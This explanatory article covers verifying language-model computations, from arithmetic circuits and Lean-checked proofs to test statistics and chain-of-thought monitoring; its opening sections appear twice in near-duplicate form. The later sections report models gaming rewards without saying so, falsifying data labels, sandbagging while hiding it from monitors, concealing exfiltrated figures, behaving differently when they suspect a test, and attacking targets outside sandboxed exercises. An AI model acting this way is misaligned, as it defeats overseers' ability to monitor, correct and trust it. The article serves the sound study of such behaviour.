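# Verifying what an AI model is computing when its reasoning is unfamiliar

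## What there is to verify inside a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which word is likely to come next. Mechanistic interpretability studies how such programs produce their output by examining their internal calculations as well as the text they produce. Verifying a finding in this field means showing with evidence that a stated claim about a model holds over a stated range of inputs. This is harder when the model's reasoning is unfamiliar, meaning that its method, concepts or medium matches nothing the people examining it already know.

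Language models can do even addition in an unfamiliar way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the best model got 98% right. They found that the models represent each number as a point on a kind of helix, built from a straight line and four circles on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The models appear to add two numbers by adding their angles on these circles, like moving a clock hand. On the circle that repeats every 10 steps, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Together they make 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72, and 72 degrees is the position of 2, the last digit of 12.

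No school teaches addition this way. An examiner seeing this method for the first time would have a very large set of numbers and a model that gives right answers. What the examiner could claim to know about the model depends on what the numbers are and where they come from.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer of the network reads this vector and adds to it, and the running total is called the token's residual stream. In GPT-J, the open six-billion-parameter model that Kantamneni and Tegmark examined most closely, the stream is 4,096 numbers wide and passes through 28 layers.

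Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information from one token to another. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. Leaving aside some rescaling, a layer does this:

stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

At any depth, the stream is the token's starting vector plus everything earlier components have added to it. Researchers can therefore ask what a single component contributed.

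The MLP consists of neurons, 16,384 per layer in GPT-J. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation for that token. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream. More broadly, activations are all the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input, including the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a score for every possible next token.

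A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for something, such as a topic or a step in a calculation. Features often don't match single neurons, perhaps because networks represent more features than they have neurons by overlapping them (the superposition hypothesis). Researchers often train a second, sparser "replacement network" to separate the features. A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation. GPT-J's circuit for addition works roughly like this: a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last token, the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 compute the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

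Training produced this circuit, and nobody wrote it by hand. A model starts with random parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. It then predicts the next word of existing texts trillions of times, and after each attempt a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design this training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares the work to growing tomatoes, since a gardener can water and weed and still have no idea how the plant works.

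Anyone with access to a model can read every parameter and activation, which is more than any neuroscientist can measure in a brain. But these numbers are unlabeled, and reading them isn't enough to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

### Four claims about one calculation

There are at least four things an examiner might claim about a model's answer:

1. The output is right.
2. The model represents a given concept.
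3. A given mechanism produces the output.
4. Nothing else in the model matters to the output.

Each of these generally takes more evidence than the one before it, and each can hold while the next fails. A calendar question such as "What month is six months after August?" is enough to show this. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, handles such questions.

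The weakest claim to verify is that the model's output is right, and even that means little until someone states the range of inputs it covers. Across every month and every interval from one to twelve months, the model answered 82% of the questions correctly. With intervals of up to 24 months, it was always right when the answer fell within the same year, but right only 55% of the time when the count had to continue past December. When Feucht and colleagues reworded the question to ask about a pregnant woman's due date, accuracy fell to 19%.

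Right answers also leave the inside of the model open. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that two models with identical behaviour may run on radically different computations. Someone who saw only Llama's correct answers might guess that it works out the month as a position on a twelve-month circle. Feucht and colleagues looked for that circle with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from activations. At the last token, where the model combines the month with the interval, the answer starts to emerge by layer 18, but the probe could not reliably find a circle there until layers 22 to 25. (A probe can miss things, so this is weaker than proof that no circle exists earlier.)

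The reverse also happens, so the four claims do not follow a strict logical order. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the months arranged in a neat circle inside GPT-2, an older and smaller model. But GPT-2 answered only 10 of 144 calendar questions correctly, while guessing would give about 12.

Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months at the token that names the month. Experiments on two other models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, gave some reason to think that models use such circles to compute their answers. Engels and colleagues moved the activation from one point of the circle to another. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. These models may count around the circle, but the experiment does not establish this.

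In Llama-3.1-8B that conclusion is wrong. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then maps 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying activations between prompts. When they copied the relevant activations from a calendar question into an ordinary sum, the model gave the calendar question's hidden total, such as 14, in over 60% of cases (sometimes as 114), and never a month. When they copied from "6+8=" into a calendar question, the output became February. The model represents the concept in the expected shape, but it doesn't produce the answer by the mechanism that shape suggests.

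I don't think this refutes the earlier experiments, because changing the circle may well change which month the later layers add to.

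## What there is to verify inside a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which word is likely to come next. Mechanistic interpretability studies how such programs arrive at their output by examining their internal calculations as well as the text they produce. Verifying a finding in this field means showing with evidence that a claim about a model holds over a stated range of inputs. This is harder when the model's reasoning is unfamiliar, meaning that its method, concepts or medium matches nothing researchers already know.

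Even addition can be unfamiliar in this sense. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the best model got 98% right. The models represent each number as a point on a kind of helix, built from a straight line and four circles on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. They appear to add by moving around these circles, as a clock hand moves around a dial. On the circle that repeats every 10 steps, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Together they make 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72, and 72 degrees is the position of 2, the last digit of 12.

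Schools do not teach addition this way. An examiner who came across this method for the first time would have a very large set of numbers and a model that gives right answers. What the examiner could claim to know about the model depends on what the numbers are and where they come from.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-J, the open six-billion-parameter model that Kantamneni and Tegmark examined most closely, has 28 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide.

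Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information from one token to another. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. Leaving aside some rescaling, a layer does this:

stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

At any depth, the stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. Researchers can therefore ask what a single component contributed.

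The MLP consists of neurons, 16,384 per layer in GPT-J. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation for that token. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the product to the stream. "Activations" can also mean all the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input, including the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a score for every possible next token.

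A feature is a pattern of activation that represents something, such as a topic or a step in a calculation. Features often don't correspond to single neurons, perhaps because networks represent more features than they have neurons by overlapping them (the superposition hypothesis). Researchers often train a second, sparser "replacement network" to separate them. A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation. In rough outline, GPT-J's circuit for addition uses a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, to move the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 then compute the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

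A language model's circuits form during training, rather than being written by a programmer. The model starts with random parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. It then predicts the next word of existing texts trillions of times, and after each attempt a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design this training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares the work to growing tomatoes, since a gardener can water and weed without knowing how the plant works.

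Anyone who has a copy of a language model can read every parameter and activation, which is more than any neuroscientist can get from a brain. But these numbers are not labeled with what they represent, and by themselves they do not let anyone predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

### Four claims about one calculation

There are at least four things an examiner might claim about a model's answer:

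1. The output is right.
2. The model represents a given concept.
3. A given mechanism produces the output.
4. Nothing else in the model matters to the output.

Each of these generally takes more evidence than the one before it, and each can hold while the next fails. The question "What month is six months after August?" is enough to show this. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, handles such calendar questions in *Arithmetic in the Wild*.

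The weakest claim to verify about a model is that its output is right, and even that means little until someone states the range of inputs it covers. The model was asked to count forward from a given month, and it got 82% of the answers right across every starting month and every interval from one to twelve months. With intervals of up to 24 months, it was always right when the answer fell in the same year, but right only 55% of the time when the count went past December. When Feucht and colleagues turned the question into one about a pregnant woman's due date, accuracy fell to 19%.

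Right answers also leave the inside of the model open. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that two models with identical behaviour may run on radically different computations. Someone who saw only Llama's correct answers might guess that it works out the month as a position on a twelve-month circle. Feucht and colleagues looked for that circle with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from activations. At the last token, where the model combines the month with the interval, the answer starts to emerge by layer 18, but the probe could not reliably find a circle there until layers 22 to 25. (A probe can miss things, so this is weaker than proof that no circle exists earlier.)

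The reverse also happens, so the four claims do not follow a strict logical order. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found the months arranged in a circle inside GPT-2, an older and smaller model. But GPT-2 answered only 10 of 144 calendar questions correctly, slightly fewer than the 12 or so expected from guessing.

Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as points on a circle, at the token that names the month. There was some reason to think that models use such circles to compute their answers. In two other models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues moved the activation from one point on the circle to another. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation for that token. This result could mean that the models count around the circle, but it doesn't establish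 that they do.

For Llama-3.1-8B that conclusion is wrong. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then maps 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying activations between prompts. When they copied the relevant activations from calendar questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the calendar question's hidden total, such as 14, in over 60% of cases (sometimes as 114), and never a month. When they copied from sums into calendar questions, the model converted a total of 14 to February. The model represents the concept in the expected shape, but it produces the answer by a different mechanism from the one that shape suggests.

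This need not contradict the earlier experiments, since moving a point on the circle may only change which month the later layers add to. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate several steps that people often conflate when they claim to have found a mechanism. An experiment can show that changing a component changes the output. Showing which operation the component performs takes more evidence, and showing how the various operations depend on one another takes more still. The experiments on the circle showed that changing it changes the output, but describing it as a dial was a guess about which operation it performs.

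Even if base-ten addition is the right mechanism, it may not be the whole explanation. Feucht and colleagues traced the adding to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Setting all 28 to zero cut accuracy on the months from 81% to 37%. Chance is 8%, so something else in the model still gets many of the answers right. Keeping only these 28 and silencing every other neuron in layer 18 left accuracy at 78%, but all the other layers were still running. Those layers also turn 14 into February, and Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how.

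The fourth claim, which matters most to anyone worried about hidden behaviour, is hard to establish for a more general reason too. Models often contain several groups of components that do the same thing, and when a researcher switches one part off, others sometimes take over its function. Hu and colleagues note that the amount of this self-repair varies from input to input. An examiner who disables a component and sees no change therefore cannot conclude that the component was idle. Much of the computation in larger models also goes unobserved. The method in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) captured only a fraction of what the company's model Claude computes, even on short and simple prompts.

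### Verifying is not the same as understanding

Whether a person who has verified a mechanism also understands it depends partly on what "understand" means, and usage varies. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies a stricter standard in science: successful prediction is necessary for deep understanding but not sufficient. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that "mechanistic description" has no agreed formal definition either. An examiner does best to write down exactly what a proposed mechanism includes before testing it.

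A researcher can verify a claim about a model without understanding, in the everyday sense, how the model works, and the reverse is also possible. The helix is an example of the first. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activations for a number with the matching point on their fitted helix and measured how far this restored the score of the right answer. The helix restored 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activations. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. These results are good evidence that the model uses the helix. Yet Kantamneni and Tegmark "do not know the exact mechanism" by which the helices for two numbers become the helix for their sum. They suspect a trigonometric identity such as cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but could not isolate that step.

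People can also feel they understand a model's method when the model uses a different one. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and one that determines its last digit. When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the familiar school method of carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

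A familiar picture, such as a dial, can mislead in the same way. The days of the week also form a ring inside language models, and Engels and colleagues found that "very late" on a given day sits a little closer to the following day, as it would on a dial that measures time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the ring works like such a dial in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. A phrase like "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Pushing the activation along the ring towards the next day had almost no effect on the model's predicted hour. The ring behaves more like seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

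### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

A model's reasoning can be unfamiliar because it is a new algorithm built from known concepts, because it relies on a concept people lack, or because the model never puts it into words. Each poses a different problem for someone trying to verify the reasoning.

New algorithms are the mildest case. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo a fixed number (as hours wrap around on a clock) using a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only afterwards. But the mathematics was already in textbooks, so once somebody thought of the hypothesis, they could state it precisely and test it. Llama's detour through 14 is similar.

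It is hard to state the claim that a model represents a particular concept when people lack that concept. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts, and they deliberately include concepts with no natural description in human terms. It is less clear whether models hold many important concepts of this kind. Sharkey and colleagues argue that when an AI system outperforms every tool people have designed for a scientific problem, it probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know, citing protein structure prediction as an example. This inference from performance does not identify any particular concept. An examiner could still label an unnamed pattern, record when it occurs and see what changes when it is removed, and so verify something about its role without knowing what it means. According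 to Barez and colleagues, most research so far has looked at concepts that people readily understand.

A model's unwritten reasoning can be ordinary in content. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas before answering "Austin", even if the word "Texas" never appears in the text. When Anthropic's researchers replaced these with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". In another experiment, Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for the rhyme "rabbit" were active before Claude began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed them, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead.

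Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, may not match the model's computation. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but Anthropic's tools showed no trace of it.

The three kinds can occur together. For example, the 14 that Llama computes is a step in an unexpected algorithm and never appears in the answer. A harder case would be a model that uses concepts nobody has and doesn't write its reasoning out, because an examiner would have no text to check and no words to describe the reasoning.

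## Checking answers, test behaviour and written reasoning before looking inside

An examiner can learn a good deal about a model without reading its activations. Some answers come with evidence that shows they are right. For the others, the examiner can run the model on many test cases or read the reasoning it writes before it answers. These checks usually take less work than tracing a mechanism, and for some purposes they are enough.

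### Answers that carry their own proof

A certificate is an object that shows an answer is right, whatever method produced it. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a sudoku puzzle. Filling in the grid may take an hour, but anyone can check the rows, columns and boxes of a finished grid in a minute or two.

Claude Fable, a model from Anthropic, produced a certificate of this kind in July 2026, when it found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one point into another by computing each new coordinate with a polynomial. Such a map has a Jacobian determinant, which roughly measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near a given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has an inverse and never sends two points to the same place. The Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge posted this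 map, which appears in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*:

- new x = (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy)
- new y = y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy)
- new z = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Routine algebra is enough to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere, and the rest is arithmetic. The point (1, 0, 2) goes to (2, 6, 0). So does (0, 6, −142), because −142 + 6² × 4 = 2. Since two points go to the same place, the conjecture is false. Mathematicians did not need to know how Claude had come up with the map to check the result, and they had verified it by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

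Most proofs are too long to check this way, but a computer can check them if someone writes them in a formal language. Lean is a program that checks every step of such a proof against fixed rules of logic. A proof that Lean accepts is right, whether a person or a model wrote it. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the idea that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) reports that the proof passed Lean. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the announced result, but this takes far less work than checking the proof.

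Experts now rely on Lean for results they haven't read. OpenAI announced a proof of a theorem in quantum information theory that had been open since 2016. Yuen, who had proved the weaker 2016 theorem, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* of presuming the proof correct before looking at it, partly because of a reported Lean version. Experts can also come to understand a proof later. An AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speedups, and the proof has a Lean certificate. Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have since gone through it and understood it. In another case, OpenAI had outside mathematicians check a model's disproof of a geometry conjecture, and the mathematicians also wrote a companion paper explaining it.

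Certificates are getting easier to make. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models wrote a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But each certificate covers only one answer, so the model's next answer needs its own, and a certificate doesn't show how the model computed the answer.

An answer key gives weaker evidence than a certificate, because it records what an expert believes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists and compared several AI agents' final answers with the experts' own. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right, though its score looked lower at first because several of its answers did not match the key. When the organisers asked the experts about these problems, the experts found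 subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions showed that Astra's answers had been right.

Each of these corrections began with a disagreement between the expert and the model, so no one would have had a reason to look for an error that both had made. The two are unlikely to make the same error in a long numerical answer if they work independently, but some of the physicists had used AI tools on their own solutions.

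### What a run of passed tests establishes

Many questions about a model have no certificate or answer key. For example, a company may want to know whether a model will ever delete a customer's files without asking. It can run the model many times and count the failures.

Suppose the model passes 10,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. So the examiner can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.03%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, since the bound after n tests without a failure is about 3/n.

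At ten million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.03% would still mean 3,000 failures a day. The examiner would need about 30 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one a day. The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real uses and that the examiner notices every failure. If the examiner misses half of them, the bound doubles.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which Astra responded to 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees' past work, while another model simulated the results of its actions. A monitoring model graded misbehaviour on a scale up to 4. It rated 34 responses at severity 3, which includes deleting cloud data without asking, and none at severity 4, which means misbehaviour as part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, the rate of severity-4 behaviour is probably below one in 18,000. This estimate applies only to tasks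 like those of OpenAI's staff, and only to behaviour that the monitor would recognise.

A small change to a prompt can greatly change how often a model misbehaves. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. In 20,000 runs, the prompt included an explanation of how inaccurate data would cause harm, and Astra falsified no data labels. That puts the failure rate for this prompt below 0.015%. Without the explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. An examiner who tested only the first prompt would have had a valid bound for that prompt, but the failure rate on the second was about eleven times higher than the bound.

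Passing tests also doesn't show which method a model uses. Two programs could add whole numbers from 0 to 99, one by applying a rule for addition and the other by looking up each sum in a table with 10,000 entries. They would give the same answers throughout that range, so no test within it could tell them apart. A question outside the range, such as 100 + 7, would distinguish them because the table has no entry for it.

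With larger numbers, tests can rule out a stored table of answers. There are 10^40 ordered pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits, far more than any model could store. If a model correctly adds 10,000 pairs chosen at random from these, it must be using some rule for nearly all of them. The tests don't reveal which rule, because a model that turns numbers into positions on circles and a model that carries the 1 would both pass. A program that gets one pair in a billion wrong would almost certainly pass too, since 10,000 random tests have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such a pair. Someone who hides a behaviour in a model can choose a trigger at least this rare.

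Real models combine recall with calculation, and wrong answers can show this better than right ones. Astra scored 98% on the physics problems with web access and 92% without it, and for most agents the difference was small. Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. On one problem set in four-dimensional spacetime, two weaker agents used formulas from a published paper that are valid only in five dimensions. The error made it possible to trace the formulas to that paper. If the problem had been set in five dimensions, the same copying would have produced a right answer and gone unnoticed.

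### When the model recognises the test

Counting failures in a test is a reliable guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Models can often tell the difference, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes an experiment on whether this matters. Researchers found patterns of activation linked to the model's suspicion that a situation was artificial, then suppressed them during tests designed to tempt the model into harmful behaviour. In some cases the model misbehaved more often than before.

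This suggests that part of the model's good behaviour depended on its recognising the test. It doesn't prove that, because suppressing the patterns may also have had other effects on the model. But if the model responds to signs that it is being tested, inputs without those signs lie outside the tested range. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't extend that range, because the new tests contain the same signs.

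Newer models' written reasoning more often mentions the possibility of a test. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's tests, the figure for Astra was 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo, which had little time for its evaluation, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

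A failed test can be ambiguous for the same reason. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulated hacking exercises, and in some of them it attacked internet targets outside the exercise. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. AISI does not yet know whether Astra behaves this way, but notes that in earlier real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they exceeded their limits.

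Evaluators can partly correct for test awareness by excluding every case in which the model mentions a test. When OpenAI did this, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the whole improvement, but it excludes only cases where the model states its awareness. Anthropic has found unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6.

### Whether the written reasoning is faithful

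A chain of thought can omit or misdescribe what determined the answer. Claude, for example, gave a false account of how it did arithmetic.

To measure how often this happens, researchers need to know something about the real cause of an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) supplied a cause themselves. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the cause, so they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

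The same researchers also trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring gave away which answer would earn a reward. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six environments, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These experiments can show that a chain of thought is incomplete but not that it is faithful, because a model that mentions the hint may still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning. The hints were also easy to use without much thought, and a model may have to write more down when a problem is hard. Someone who wants to catch misbehaviour may need only a clue in the text, not a complete account.

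OpenAI therefore measures what it calls monitorability, which is whether a second model, the monitor, can work out some property of the first model's behaviour from what it reads. It built 13 evaluations for this, covering 24 environments. Some evaluations follow the same plan as the hint experiment. In others, the task has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor must predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

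The score is the share of true cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it leaves unflagged. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

By this measure, Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the gap comes from Astra's chains of thought being shorter. More of them are empty or nearly so, and they often lack the evidence the monitor needs. The gap mostly closes when Astra writes at length, but not everywhere. For example, on one set of health questions, information the researchers had added shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in its chain of thought looked independent of that information.

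Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol. In one task, though, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures. Sol hid them in subtle ways, such as in the first letters of lines, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous blocks of code. OpenAI concluded that Astra was no less intent on hiding the figures but was worse at it.

A faithful chain of thought is also of little use if nobody can read it. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) studied 14 reasoning models and found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, often made the reasoning illegible. All the models except Claude would drift into fragments that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then return to clear prose for the answer. The reasoning became less legible on harder questions.

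It isn't clear how much the illegible parts of a model's reasoning contribute to its answer. When Jose made a model answer using only the legible parts, accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts seem to matter. Yet when a model answered the same question several times, its more legible attempts were no more or less likely to be right. Some of the strange text may be left over from training and have no effect on the answer. An examiner therefore can't assume either that an illegible passage hides a computation or that it is noise. In AISI's tests, Astra's reasoning was compressed but generally understandable, with more phrases of unclear meaning than in earlier models.

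### Reasoning the model controls or never writes

Reading the chain of thought works best if the model can't easily shape it. Until recently, it was fair to assume that models couldn't. Earlier work by OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when they knew someone was monitoring them.

Astra is much better at controlling its written reasoning. When the researchers told it to alternate capital and small letters throughout its reasoning, it solved a physics problem that way. When they told it to think about anything except the question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. The table compares the two models on four measures.

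| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about its chain of thought, at 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 60.9% | 16.1% |
| Obeys an instruction about its chain of thought (AISI) | 93% | 48% |
| Monitor detects deliberate wrong answers when the model tries to hide them (OpenAI) | under 11% | nearly 100% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

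The third row comes from an experiment on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers told both models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor that read Sol's reasoning still caught nearly all the questions Sol had failed on purpose, but it caught few of Astra's. Astra was following instructions, so this tested its ability to hide sandbagging, not its tendency to sandbag. If Astra sandbagged on its own initiative, its chain of thought probably wouldn't reveal it.

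Just telling Astra about a monitor can also change what it writes. In another experiment, the researchers told Astra to attack a decoy server, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught every successful attack. When they added a message saying that such a monitor was present, without telling Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less, the monitor caught fewer attacks, and some successful attacks had no written reasoning. When the researchers told Astra to evade the monitor, it caught even fewer. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

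The last row of the table matters most for unfamiliar reasoning. AISI measures a problem's length by how long it takes a person to solve, and Astra can now solve competition problems about half an hour long without writing any intermediate steps. AISI warns that this figure may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. Even so, the trend means that a growing share of a model's computation can happen outside the text it writes, so an honest chain of thought may still contain nothing about how the model found the answer.

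Astra doesn't seem able to disguise long reasoning as something else. OpenAI gave it programming tasks and told it to secretly solve an unrelated maths problem and hide the result in its code. Astra normally needed at least 1,000 tokens to solve these problems. It solved some of them, but a monitor that could see everything detected the hidden work each time. However, the monitor was set up to look for stray mathematics, and in real use nobody would know what kind of hidden task to look for.

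The reasons written reasoning is becoming less informative are partly unknown. One possible cause is training that rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, which could teach it to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing what it does. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic did this by accident in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. This gives an examiner less reason to trust that model's chain of thought, even if no one finds a false statement in it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra, but during reinforcement learning Astra still became better at controlling its reasoning and at working without written reasoning.

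In July 2025, around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere called chain-of-thought monitoring a new and fragile opportunity (TNW, 2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the decline in Astra as a trend the company takes seriously and a reason to develop ways of auditing models beyond their chains of thought. One alternative the company is investigating is monitoring the model's activations directly.

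## Choosing the units: neurons or learned features

An examiner who turns from a model's text to its activations can read either the model's own neurons or "learned features". To get learned features, the examiner trains a replacement network that re-expresses the activations as a longer list of these features. After about 2023, most interpretability researchers chose learned features because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In autumn 2026, researchers at Anthropic and Goodfire argued that neurons are easier to read than the field had assumed.

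### What superposition predicts

InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, has a neuron that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and this one became the standard example. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that the network's features overlap.

A layer with only two neurons is enough to show how this could work. Its activations are points on a plane, and three features can share the plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

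- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, a later layer can multiply the two activations by that feature's coordinates, add the results and ignore anything below zero. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for the others, so the later layer detects only A. If A and B are present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each feature registers at half strength. If all three are present, their activations cancel out. The scheme works only when features rarely occur together. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, because different features can produce the same activation, as B and C do in the first neuron.

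Larger layers have much more room for features. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√4096, or about 1.6%. If 100 features are present at once, their overlaps with any other feature add up to noise of about √100 × 1.6%, or 16% of a feature's full strength. A network can filter out most noise of that size with a threshold.

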